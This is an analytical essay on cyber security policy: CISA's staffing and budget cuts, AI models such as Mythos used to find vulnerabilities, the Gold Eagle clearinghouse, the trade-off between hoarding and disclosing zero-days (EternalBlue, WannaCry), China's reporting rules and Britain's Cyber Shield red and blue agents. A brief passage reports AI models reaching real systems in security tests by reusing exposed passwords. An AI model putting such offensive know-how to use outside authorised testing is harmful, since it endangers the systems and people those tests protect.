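### CISA's staff and its access to AI models

CISA's staff has shrunk much faster than its budget. The agency employed 3,395 people in September 2024, 3,178 a year later and 2,285 in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Staff numbers fell by a third over that period, and four-fifths of the drop came in the final six months. News outlets had reported a loss of a third by July 2025. The official count probably lagged because many people who accepted the government's offer to resign stayed on the payroll until the end of September.

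A 9% budget cut cannot account for a 33% fall in staff, and most of the departures came before Congress had enacted any cut. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reports that many people left through buyouts, which the administration did not need Congress to approve.

The staffing figures in the 2027 request are also misleading on their own. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the request would eliminate 867 positions and bring CISA down to 2,865 employees. Most of the positions to be cut were already empty, and CISA had 580 fewer employees in March than the request allows, so it could still hire.

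Congress tried to stop the decline. In the statement accompanying the 2026 bill, lawmakers told CISA to keep enough staff to carry out its legal duties, according to CyberScoop's *Congressional appropriators move to extend information-sharing law, fund CISA*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bill Summary* lists $20 million to reverse cuts to critical posts. Lawmakers wrote this in January, but the bill did not become law until 30 April.

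A dispute over immigration enforcement caused the delay and left DHS without a budget from 14 February to 30 April. During such a lapse, CISA's staff either stay at home or work without pay. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first defenders on 7 April, CISA had been without funding for more than seven weeks.

CISA was not among the first to get the model, although other federal agencies were. Its chief AI officer had left in 2025, and nobody had replaced her. Industry sources told Axios that companies no longer knew whom at CISA to send threat information to, and that the agency had little influence on the government's response to Mythos. Tracking dangerous vulnerabilities and warning people about them had until then been mainly CISA's job, but a draft executive order from the same period called for the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities and fixes, with CISA as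 one of several agencies helping.

It is hard to say how much protection the country lost. Some experts doubted that CISA was effective at securing infrastructure even before the cuts. CISA could tell a water utility to install a patch without using Mythos, and the utility may have ignored the advice anyway. The bigger loss may be the work that private companies have little reason to do. Cybersecurity Dive notes that the 2027 request would shrink CISA's nationwide force of security advisers and sharply reduce training for infrastructure operators. These services mostly help organisations that cannot easily buy their own.

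The administration has since changed direction somewhat. CISA's acting director told staff that it planned to hire more than 300 people for critical jobs, and the House bill includes $31 million for such hiring. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in June that the department would rebuild parts of CISA, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*. In November, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, head of security at the software company Palantir, to lead CISA.

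### The administration's reasons

The administration says it is returning CISA to its main job. The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of Homeland Security*, a chapter of the president's 2027 budget, describes that job as securing cyberspace and protecting critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the budget, officials wrote that the cuts remove "weaponization and waste". They alleged that CISA's work on misinformation and its offices for dealing with outside groups had helped to censor Americans and had targeted the president. They also argued that some programmes duplicated state and federal ones.

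Some of the cuts fit this explanation, because ending school safety or election security programmes does not directly weaken the country's ability to find intruders or repair software. The cuts to the offices for outside engagement do not fit it, because CISA uses those offices to reach the companies and local governments that own most American infrastructure. Jiwon Ma, a policy analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues in The Cipher Brief that the administration is removing the contacts its stated mission depends on.

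The request also includes no money for the National Cybersecurity Protection System, which detects intrusions into federal networks. CISA had been moving parts of the system into a newer programme, so some of the money may have gone there rather than been cut from the core mission.

### How much the government spends on attack

Civilian agencies expect to spend $12.46 billion on cybersecurity in 2026 and $12.23 billion in 2027, according to tables the White House released with its 2027 budget. The $250 million a year for attack is about 2% of each year's total, so comparing total spending gives a very different picture from comparing recent changes.

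Civilian spending has also been fairly stable. The administration's request for 2026 was $1.23 billion, or 10%, below the 2024 level, but Congress restored much of the money, bringing 2026 spending back to roughly the 2024 level. GovWin's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* puts the decline at DHS in 2027 at about $222 million, nearly all of the net fall across civilian agencies. Increases and cuts at other departments roughly cancel out. For example, the Energy Department's cyber security office would lose $40 million of the $200 million it had in 2025, while the Treasury would get $15 million more for work that includes cyber security.

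Much of the $12 billion pays for agencies to protect their own computers. Better login security at a tax office, for example, does not help a hospital. CISA's $2.6 billion is a much better measure of what the government spends on helping others, though it also includes the protection of federal networks.

The Pentagon publishes a separate budget for cyberspace activities. It requested about $14.5 billion for 2025, roughly half of it for cybersecurity, mainly protecting military networks. Most of the rest was for cyberspace operations, which include both attack and defence. The Pentagon originally planned 133 teams for Cyber Command, which runs these operations, and assigned 68 of them to protect networks. Even if all the operations money went to attack, published federal spending on defence would still be more than twice as large.

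The NSA and the CIA break into foreign systems, but their budgets are classified, so outsiders cannot count what this costs. The amounts could be very large without standing out. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill worth nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and $10 billion for hacking would be less than 1% of that.

The best-known estimate that includes secret spending came from Reuters in March 2017. Senior intelligence officials told Reuters that about 90% of federal spending on cyber programmes went to offensive efforts. Rick Ledgett, then the departing deputy director of the NSA, confirmed the figure and agreed that it was lopsided. The officials defined offence broadly, to cover breaking into adversaries' computers, listening to their communications and developing ways to disable their infrastructure. Much of this is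 espionage, which the NSA would do in some form even if nobody attacked infrastructure.

The officials must also have defined defence narrowly. The Obama administration had asked for $19 billion for cybersecurity across the government for 2017. If that had been the other 10%, attack would have cost:

$19 billion × 9 = $171 billion

The entire US intelligence budget that year was about $73 billion. The 90% figure can only be right if it leaves out most of what agencies spent on ordinary security, though it may still fairly describe the intelligence agencies' own cyber programmes. Reuters also cited leaked documents from 2013, in which cybersecurity received 8% of a secret intelligence budget of about $50 billion. Both figures are old, and neither covers how the government divides its AI spending between attack and defence.

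### Security spending outside the US government

Published spending favours defence even more when private spending is included. The research firm Gartner projected that organisations worldwide would spend $213 billion on information security in 2025, about 850 times the yearly average of the new US money for attack. There is no similar total for worldwide spending on attack, because governments keep their spending secret and criminals do not report theirs.

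NATO has reported a much faster increase. Konkel and DiMolfetta (2026), in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says*, reported in December that the alliance's spending on cyber defence had grown tenfold and that it was using AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems. Annual spending rose from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of millions, according to InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. That is still much less than CISA's budget of $2.6 billion, but NATO's members also have their own, far larger cyber defence budgets.

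The increase is still relevant because of NATO's stated reasons for it. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, the alliance's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, named Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as the main threats. He also said that AI could shorten the time between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it from years to hours or even minutes. In November, OpenAI announced that NATO would use its models through the Daybreak programme to find vulnerabilities, analyse threats and respond to incidents faster.

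### What the totals can't show

Defence would probably cost more than attack even if a government cared about both equally. Suppose a country has 1,000 important systems and protecting each one well costs $1 million a year, or $1 billion in total. A foreign intelligence service with $20 million can look for the few systems whose owners have fallen behind on security and concentrate on those. It may be able to disable the power grid with a fiftieth of what the country spends on defence.

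If AI made attacks cheaper, so that protecting each system cost $2 million, the country could double its spending on defence without making anyone safer. Higher defensive spending can therefore be a sign that attackers are gaining ground. Spending could also fall while security improved, if AI allowed one analyst to do the work of five. The $213 billion shows that many organisations take the threat seriously, but not that they have enough protection.

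CISA has to keep out Chinese and Russian intelligence services and criminal gangs, not the US government's own hackers, so whether it has enough money depends on what those groups can do and how exposed American systems are. Doubling Cyber Command's budget would not make CISA's job twice as hard, and might make it easier if the military used the money to disable servers that foreign hackers were using against American hospitals.

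Recent decisions are better evidence of the government's priorities than the totals, because they show where it chose to put additional money. The 2025 budget law gave DHS $191 billion on top of its ordinary budget. The Congressional Research Service lists seven parts of the department that received some of it, and CISA is not among them. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) got about $75 billion and the border agency about $65 billion.

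### Money for AI in particular

Very few budget figures separate AI from other cyber spending. The clearest is also in the 2025 budget law, which provides $250 million to expand Cyber Command's work on AI. This is more than eight times the prize fund of the AI Cyber Challenge, the government's best-known investment in AI for cyber defence. But Cyber Command both protects military networks and attacks foreign ones, and the law does not divide the money between the two.

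The 2027 request would cut funding for a group of AI specialists and software developers at DHS headquarters by $33 million compared with the 2026 request, according to the Congressional Research Service. The group builds tools for the whole department, including its immigration and disaster agencies, so the cut only partly concerns cyber defence.

These figures show more military than civilian spending, which weakly supports the claim that AI for attack gets more federal money than AI for defence. But they probably omit the largest sums. An intelligence agency that uses a frontier model to find zero-days will not publish what it pays, and a civilian agency that buys a security product with AI built in will record it as ordinary cybersecurity. Much of the help that defenders get, such as the usage credits that Anthropic gave to Glasswing's members, also never appears in a federal budget.

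### Rivalry with other states or domestic politics

Rivalry with China is a good explanation for the $1 billion. Congress gave the money to Indo-Pacific Command, the military command whose region includes China. Tom's Hardware notes that the law specifies little else about how to spend it.

Rivalry with China is a poor explanation for the cuts to CISA. If the administration had cut cyber defence to keep up with China's attack capabilities, officials would probably have moved money or staff from CISA to the military, or at least argued that attack was the better investment. The reasons they published were censorship, waste and duplication. The savings would also have made little difference to the military. According to Security Management's *White House Budget Proposal Would Spike Spending for Defense*, the administration asked for $1.5 trillion for national defence in 2027, and the $707 million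 is less than 0.05% of that.

Domestic politics explains much more. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that he associates CISA with its former director, Chris Krebs, who declared the 2020 election secure after Trump lost it. In April 2025 the administration suspended the security clearances of employees at SentinelOne, a cyber security company, because Krebs worked there. One anonymous source is weak evidence for a president's motives, but the action against SentinelOne is public, and the budget includes a complaint that CISA's programmes were used to "target the president".

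CISA also lost out to immigration enforcement, which is the administration's main priority at DHS. Between September 2025 and March 2026, ICE grew by about 7,300 people, more than three times CISA's remaining staff. The dispute that left CISA without funding for eleven weeks was also about immigration, and ICE could keep operating because it had money from the 2025 law.

A weaker version of the competition argument is harder to rule out. Governments that see cyber security mainly as a contest with rival states may come to treat it as the military's job and give less attention to a civilian agency such as CISA, which advises water utilities. This could happen without anyone moving money from one to the other. It would fit the 2025 law, in which Congress provided $1 billion for cyber attack and nothing for CISA. But if this were happening, the people who worry most about China would care least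 about CISA, and the debate in Congress has gone the other way. House Republicans justified their $31 million for new CISA staff by citing threats from adversaries "such as China", and Democrats criticised the wider cuts by citing foreign attacks on hospitals, utilities and schools.

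## When governments keep vulnerabilities secret for their own use

A government can weaken cyber defence by keeping vulnerabilities secret, even if its budgets don't change. When one of its agencies finds a zero-day, it can tell the software's maker, who can then release a patch, or it can keep the vulnerability secret and use it to break into other countries' systems. *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2014) describes both options as important US policy goals. A patch protects everyone who uses the software, including US enemies the NSA could otherwise listen in on.

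### Why each state may keep what it finds

Suppose two rival states use the same operating system and each has found a different vulnerability in it. A state that keeps its vulnerability secret gains 3 points in intelligence, and its rival loses 5 points. Reporting it changes neither state's score. These numbers are invented, and only their order matters. State A's result comes first in each cell.

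| | B reports | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **A keeps** | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

If B reports its vulnerability, A gets 3 by keeping its own secret and 0 by reporting it. If B keeps its vulnerability secret, A gets −2 by doing the same and −5 by reporting. A therefore does better by keeping its vulnerability secret, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both keep their vulnerabilities secret and get −2 each, when they would have got 0 each if both had reported. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

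States can sometimes escape such a dilemma by making an agreement and punishing whoever breaks it. That is very hard here because A can see the vulnerabilities B reports but not the ones B keeps.

The table leaves out the risk to a state's own citizens. A's hospitals and banks run the same operating system, so A's secret can hurt A if criminals or another state discover it. Suppose that would cost A 10 points, and the chance of it happening within a year is p. A's yearly gain from keeping the vulnerability, compared with reporting it, is then:

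3 − 10p

If p is below 0.3, A still gains by keeping the vulnerability secret. Above 0.3, A should report it, even if B keeps secret every vulnerability it finds. Much of the argument about secrecy is about how large p is.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a vulnerability in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. When Windows converted a list of file attributes from an old format, it could set aside too little memory, and the list then overwrote the memory next to it. An attacker who sent the right messages could take control of a machine without a password or anyone clicking on anything.

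Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. One compared it to "fishing with dynamite". They said officials had discussed whether the vulnerability was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA then warned Microsoft, according to the Post, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May someone used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the health service's trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, noticed that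 the program looked for an unregistered web address before spreading. He registered the address, which stopped most copies. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

Six weeks later, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue as one of several ways to spread NotPetya, which the White House said caused $10 billion in damage. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) cites both attacks as examples of what is at stake when the US government uses vulnerabilities.

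The NSA's secrecy was only partly to blame for WannaCry. The patch had been out for 59 days, and the owners of the infected machines had not installed it. But if the NSA had reported the vulnerability in 2012, the owners would have had five years to install the patch. It would also have reached machines running Windows XP, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2014. Instead, Microsoft had to issue an emergency patch for XP after the attack began.

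EternalBlue also shows that a secret vulnerability can get out without anyone rediscovering it. An exploit can be stolen, and a target can sometimes copy one used against it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA-linked tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec suggested that the group might have rebuilt the tools after observing an American attack. Any estimate of p that counts only independent discovery is therefore too low.

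### How the US government decides

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which dates from 2010, to decide whether to keep a vulnerability secret. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have at stake. The first Trump administration published the VEP's charter in November 2017, amid concern about attacks that used the government's own lost hacking tools (The Washington Times, 2017).

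An agency that learns of a new vulnerability submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends reporting it or keeping it secret. Other agencies have five working days to object. If they can't agree, a review board decides by majority vote. Its members come from the Treasury, the CIA, the budget office, the office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the departments of State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council. Each year, the board reviews every vulnerability it has kept secret.

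Under the charter, the board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the vulnerability, how much harm they could do with it, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against how useful the vulnerability is for intelligence, police work or military operations, and whether the government could get the same results another way. It also considers the effect on American companies and on relations with other countries.

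The government has published very little about the results. The NSA has said that it historically released more than 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. Makers had already fixed some of the others, and the agency kept the rest secret for national security reasons.

That percentage does not show when the NSA disclosed vulnerabilities. Menn's *NSA says how often, not when, it discloses software flaws* cites current and former officials who said that the NSA often used vulnerabilities in its own attacks before reporting them. The vulnerability that EternalBlue exploited would still count as disclosed in that percentage, because the NSA eventually told Microsoft about it.

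Newer figures also suggest that the government often delays disclosure. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), says the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year. Ten were cases reconsidered from earlier years, so the government had apparently withheld about a quarter of the 39 before disclosing them. ODNI did not know how many of the 39 had since been patched. It published no figure for how many vulnerabilities agencies had submitted, so outsiders cannot calculate the share disclosed that year.

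Some vulnerabilities never reach the board. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* notes that Congress receives a classified count of those excluded from review. One important exception covers vulnerabilities that the government obtains under a non-disclosure agreement. Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* that such agreements are reportedly very common in the market for vulnerabilities. An agency that buys an exploit may therefore avoid review by signing the seller's usual contract.

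The VEP is also not a law. A critic quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) pointed out that any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen". In May 2017, senators introduced a bill to write the process into law, but Congress did not pass it.

### The case for secrecy

Secret vulnerabilities can yield very valuable intelligence. Former officials told the Post that the haul from EternalBlue was "unreal". A government might use a secret vulnerability to uncover a terrorist plot or learn which American companies a foreign agency has broken into, so secrecy can sometimes help defence. Police can also use one to read a suspect's phone, which does less harm to everyone else than forcing the manufacturer to weaken every phone it sells.

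Reporting one vulnerability may also do little good. The security researcher Dan Geer asked in 2014 whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one of ten vulnerabilities in a program makes it noticeably safer, but if the program has ten thousand, an attacker will use another, and the government will have given up its access for almost no gain in security.

The best evidence for keeping vulnerabilities secret is that rivals rarely find the same ones. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research institute, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders publicly disclose about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in such a collection within a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,000 vulnerabilities, mainly in browsers and Android, and estimated that two parties independently find 15% to 20% within a year.

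The estimates probably differ because the RAND exploits came from professionals, who wanted vulnerabilities that others would miss. That makes RAND's figure the better guide to a government's collection. However, it counts only public disclosures, so it misses cases where a rival agency found the same vulnerability and kept it secret.

With the invented payoffs above, keeping a vulnerability for a year is worthwhile at either rate, but the risk grows the longer it is kept. Over five years, roughly as long as the NSA kept EternalBlue, the chance that someone else finds a vulnerability is 25% at RAND's rate and 67% at a rate of 20% a year. These studies support keeping some vulnerabilities for a short time much better than they support keeping them until someone steals them.

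### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, check the findings, decide which to repair first and help distribute patches. The government launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle.

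The Treasury manages the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, partly because large banks were among the first users of Anthropic's Mythos. CISA provides most of the infrastructure. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, the clearinghouse works inside VINCE, the platform CISA already uses to coordinate vulnerability reports. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University runs VINCE.

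The order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA about the clearinghouse. It also has the NSA's director decide which AI models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose those partners.

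Participants submit vulnerabilities they have found with AI. Software then checks the reports, removes duplicates and ranks them, and analysts pass the important ones to the makers of the affected products. A company under attack still has to report the attack separately. Officials said they would also use Mythos and other closed models to look for vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

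The order provided no new money. It directed the budget office to find out whether existing grant programmes had funds available for people developing AI that detects vulnerabilities. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle used the government's "existing authorities and resources". Any redirected grants would pay for finding vulnerabilities, although fixing them is much further behind.

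Gold Eagle has published almost nothing to show whether it works. According to the launch statement, it had begun taking in vulnerabilities, but the statement did not include a number. A month later, the experts interviewed in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) still could not tell how useful it would be. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts and that reports could wait weeks or months. She also questioned putting the Treasury in charge, because researchers and maintainers have spent decades building trust with the Carnegie Mellon team and have working relationships with CISA. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, wanted the government to restaff CISA instead.

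The experts were most positive about the end of the process. The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminals are targeting, so it can tell infrastructure operators which patches to install first. It can also suggest other precautions when a machine can't be patched. That would help with a part of remediation that AI companies have found hard to speed up.

Companies also have reasons to withhold vulnerabilities. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a lawyer warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some of that liability. A White House official said in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* that without the act Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged". *Industry groups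 urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the act's protections now depend on a stopgap that expires on 11 December. Industry groups want Congress to extend them to 2035.

### Whether agencies may use what companies submit

An intelligence agency would like to have a collection of unrepaired vulnerabilities, and the Treasury had to consult the NSA, among other agencies, when setting this one up. Executive Order 14409 has no clause that stops agencies from using submitted vulnerabilities in attacks.

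The 2015 act comes closest to a ban. It lets federal agencies use information that companies share under it only for listed purposes, such as protecting computer systems, preventing serious physical or economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes. General foreign espionage is not on the list, but an agency could argue that breaking into a foreign hacker's server protects American systems, or that spying on a terrorist group prevents serious harm. The limits also apply only to information shared under the act. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein, recommends that participants get legal advice if they are unsure whether the act fully covers what they do through Gold Eagle.

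Ordinary disclosure practice limits how useful submitted vulnerabilities are for attack. Once VINCE has passed a report to the maker, the vulnerability should not stay secret for long, and the Carnegie Mellon team usually publishes after 45 days. It is unclear whether Gold Eagle will follow that schedule. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists several details the government has not explained, including how long findings will stay inside the programme and whether it will share all of them in the same way.

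So the law sets a limit, but the limit is open to interpretation, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether agencies follow it. The NSA would lose little under a plain rule that agencies may not use submitted vulnerabilities for attack, since it can search for its own. The rule would also give companies one less reason not to take part.

No such limit covers vulnerabilities that the government itself finds. If the NSA used its 30 days of early access to a model to search for zero-days, the VEP and any conditions the developer had attached would govern what it did with any it found. The CyberWire cites an Axios report that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview in the spring, even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The report does not establish whether the agency used the model for attack, defence or both.

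### China's reporting rules and 360's systems

Since September 2021, China has required any company that learns of a vulnerability in its own product to report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Researchers may not publish details before a patch is available, except in special cases, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business. An Alibaba engineer had found a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used open-source logging tool, and the company had told the tool's maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

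The rules also serve a defensive purpose, since they require companies to fix their products. But the state often learns of a vulnerability before there is a patch. The Atlantic Council reported in 2023 that the ministry shares its database with other bodies, including one connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes this as a pipeline of vulnerabilities that the state either reports to developers or keeps for attacks.

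Both the American and Chinese governments can receive details of a vulnerability before it is repaired. The main difference is that Gold Eagle is voluntary and American law restricts what agencies may do with its reports, while China's rules are compulsory and have no comparable public restriction. An American company that distrusts the NSA can report a vulnerability directly to the software's maker without telling the government.

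In 2026 the Chinese security company 360 announced two AI systems, Tulongfeng for finding vulnerabilities and Yitianzhen for automating defence and responding to incidents. According to OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment*, the company said its AI had found more than 3,400 vulnerabilities and that Chinese authorities had validated over 100. It did not say how many had reached the software's makers.

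360's history is a reason to ask whether it shares vulnerabilities with Chinese intelligence. In 2018 one of its researchers won a Chinese hacking contest with an exploit for the iPhone. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that Chinese intelligence had used the exploit to spy on Uyghurs before Apple patched the flaw two months after the contest. This doesn't show that 360 gave the exploit to Chinese intelligence, and the company is not known to have shared Tulongfeng's findings with it.

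360's founder justified the new systems by the fear of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could find the holes in Chinese networks but China could not find those in American ones. This corresponds to the −5 in the payoff table, which a state gets when only its rival keeps secrets. A state that fears American models can also use its own models to find and repair holes in its software, so OODA Loop goes too far in concluding that AI for finding vulnerabilities overwhelmingly favours attack. 360 announced a defensive system at the same time, which suggests that rivalry creates demand for both attack and defence.

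### How AI changes the choice

If many people have a model that can find the same vulnerability, a state that keeps it secret can use it for less time and takes a greater risk. In the formula above, p rises and the gain from secrecy falls. If the chance of discovery within a year rose to 50%, keeping the vulnerability secret would leave a state 2 points worse off than reporting it. This could end the prisoner's dilemma without a treaty, because each state would want to report the vulnerability regardless of what the other did.

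It therefore matters how often different models find the same vulnerabilities, but there is little evidence on this. The small models AISLE tested found flaws that Anthropic had showcased, but AISLE already knew where to look. In May, Schneier on Security (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, but equally capable models may find different ones. If a program has 100 vulnerabilities and each model finds 50, they might have all 50 in common or none.

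The AI Cyber Challenge gives a rough measure of real overlap. The seven teams' tallies added up to about 200 finds, but there were only 54 different planted vulnerabilities and about 25 others. On average, at least two or three of the seven systems found each one. This is far more overlap than RAND's 5.7% suggests, though the two figures measure different things. The teams searched the same programs in the same week, mostly with models from the same few companies, and the organisers had planted vulnerabilities they thought the systems could find. Two intelligence agencies searching all the world's software would overlap less.

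A government could also keep only the vulnerabilities that are hardest to find. If it has a better model or far more computing power than anyone else, the hardest ones it finds may stay secret until others catch up. Open-weight models have recently taken six or seven months to match the best closed models at hacking. That is a reasonable guess at how long a government can safely keep a vulnerability that only the newest models can find, so the VEP's yearly review would come too late.

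IAPS suggests another way secrecy could survive. Individual zero-days may lose value as more people find them, but a state with enough computing power could find new ones in a target's software whenever it needed them. It would no longer have to keep a stockpile, which would reduce the risk of another theft like EternalBlue's. It would also lose less by reporting a vulnerability, since it could find a replacement. But it might still not report vulnerabilities, and one that it used for a week and then abandoned would stay open to other attackers.

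Slow patching makes secrecy more attractive. Suppose a state reports a vulnerability but only half the machines get the patch, and attackers study the patch and break into the rest. The state's own side suffers half the damage, or 5 points, but it can still spy on the half of its rival's machines that remain open, which is worth 1.5. Reporting leaves it at −3.5, so secrecy is better unless the chance of discovery is above 65%, up from 30% when every machine is patched. This is a pessimistic case, since attackers won't use every patch, but it means that faster patching would both limit the damage after a report and give governments a better reason to report.

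## Britain's Cyber Shield and the difficulty of automating defence

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, both breaks into foreign networks and, through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), helps British organisations protect their own. In 2026 GCHQ announced an AI defence system called Cyber Shield, and the government allocated money for it. In September a senior NCSC official argued that defenders still could not use AI as freely as attackers can. His reasons would apply even to a well-funded defender.

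### What the NCSC wants to build

The security minister, Dan Jarvis, outlined the idea for Cyber Shield in April 2026, and GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said in May that the agency had a blueprint. The aim was to have the system running within five years in sectors such as energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

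The NCSC gave more detail on 7 July. The plan centres on pairs of AI agents, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. "Red" agents look for weaknesses as an attacker would, and "blue" agents defend the same systems in real time. The colours come from security exercises in which a human red team attacks and a human blue team defends.

Suppose a red agent at a water company finds that a remote login still accepts a former contractor's password. It could report this to the blue agent, which would disable the account, search the records for signs of misuse, and warn agents at other companies that had hired the same contractor. The red agent would then try the password again. The company would decide in advance what both agents were allowed to do.

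Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists six things the NCSC thinks the system will need:

- AI that is reliable enough to change live systems and can explain what it does
- agents that each organisation controls and that can communicate securely
- automatic discovery and repair of vulnerabilities
- a way for agents to share signs of an attack between organisations
- regular scans of important British internet addresses
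- automatic countermeasures across the whole country, such as blocking malicious web addresses

Only parts of this exist. The NCSC already does some automated scanning, and since 2017 its Protective DNS service has stopped public-sector computers from looking up known malicious web addresses. Fully autonomous repair does not exist, and people still have to check the patches written by the systems that came out of DARPA's contest. The NCSC plans to begin with tests alongside network defenders in government and critical industries. It gave no dates and admitted to "significant delivery challenges", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

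### The £130 million and the doubts

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the funding on 24 October. Cyber Shield gets £60 million, of which £25 million is a fund for British AI and security companies. Another £70 million pays for a new National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre, which will use AI to find vulnerabilities in infrastructure and the wider economy. The total is £130 million, or about $170 million.

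More than half of the money is therefore for discovery, five months after Project Glasswing showed that repair was the slower step. Discovery may be more useful here than it was in Glasswing, because an operator who learns that a machine is exposed can often disconnect it or change a setting without waiting for a patch, though someone still has to do that. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, reports the AI minister's statement that AI tools had already found 500 unknown flaws in parts of the public sector. Kevin Marriott of Immersive, a security training company, had asked Computer Weekly whether findings like these would "simply disappear into the abyss".

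Other practitioners doubt that organisations are ready for such a system. Galbraith (2026), in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, argues that success depends on execution as well as technology. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio expects old equipment and slow patching to hold Cyber Shield back. In CPO Magazine's *“Cyber Shield,” Britain’s Agentic AI Cyber Defense Project*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that an agent cannot repair a system whose owner doesn't know it exists.

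Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at CybaVerse, thinks the plan targets the wrong problem. In his experience, intruders mostly get in through weak passwords, poorly enforced login checks and bad settings, and he doubts that an AI agent would flag many of these. He probably underrates the agents. Models from four AI companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, and Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. A red agent could look for the same weaknesses.

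These critics all work for companies that sell security, and their worries sometimes match their products. Ted Miracco, whose company protects mobile apps, told CPO Magazine he worried the plan would overlook mobile devices. The complaint about unlisted machines is harder to dismiss, since it applies whichever product a buyer chooses.

### Why Chismon thinks attackers can automate more

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made the case in September. He begins the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* with software security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political.

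An attacker can usually tell when a technical problem is solved, because an exploit either works or fails and malware either contacts its owner or doesn't. An AI agent can therefore keep trying until it succeeds. Defenders often can't tell whether they have succeeded. If an agent blocks an intruder and the alarms stop, the intruder may have left or may have found a way in that doesn't set them off.

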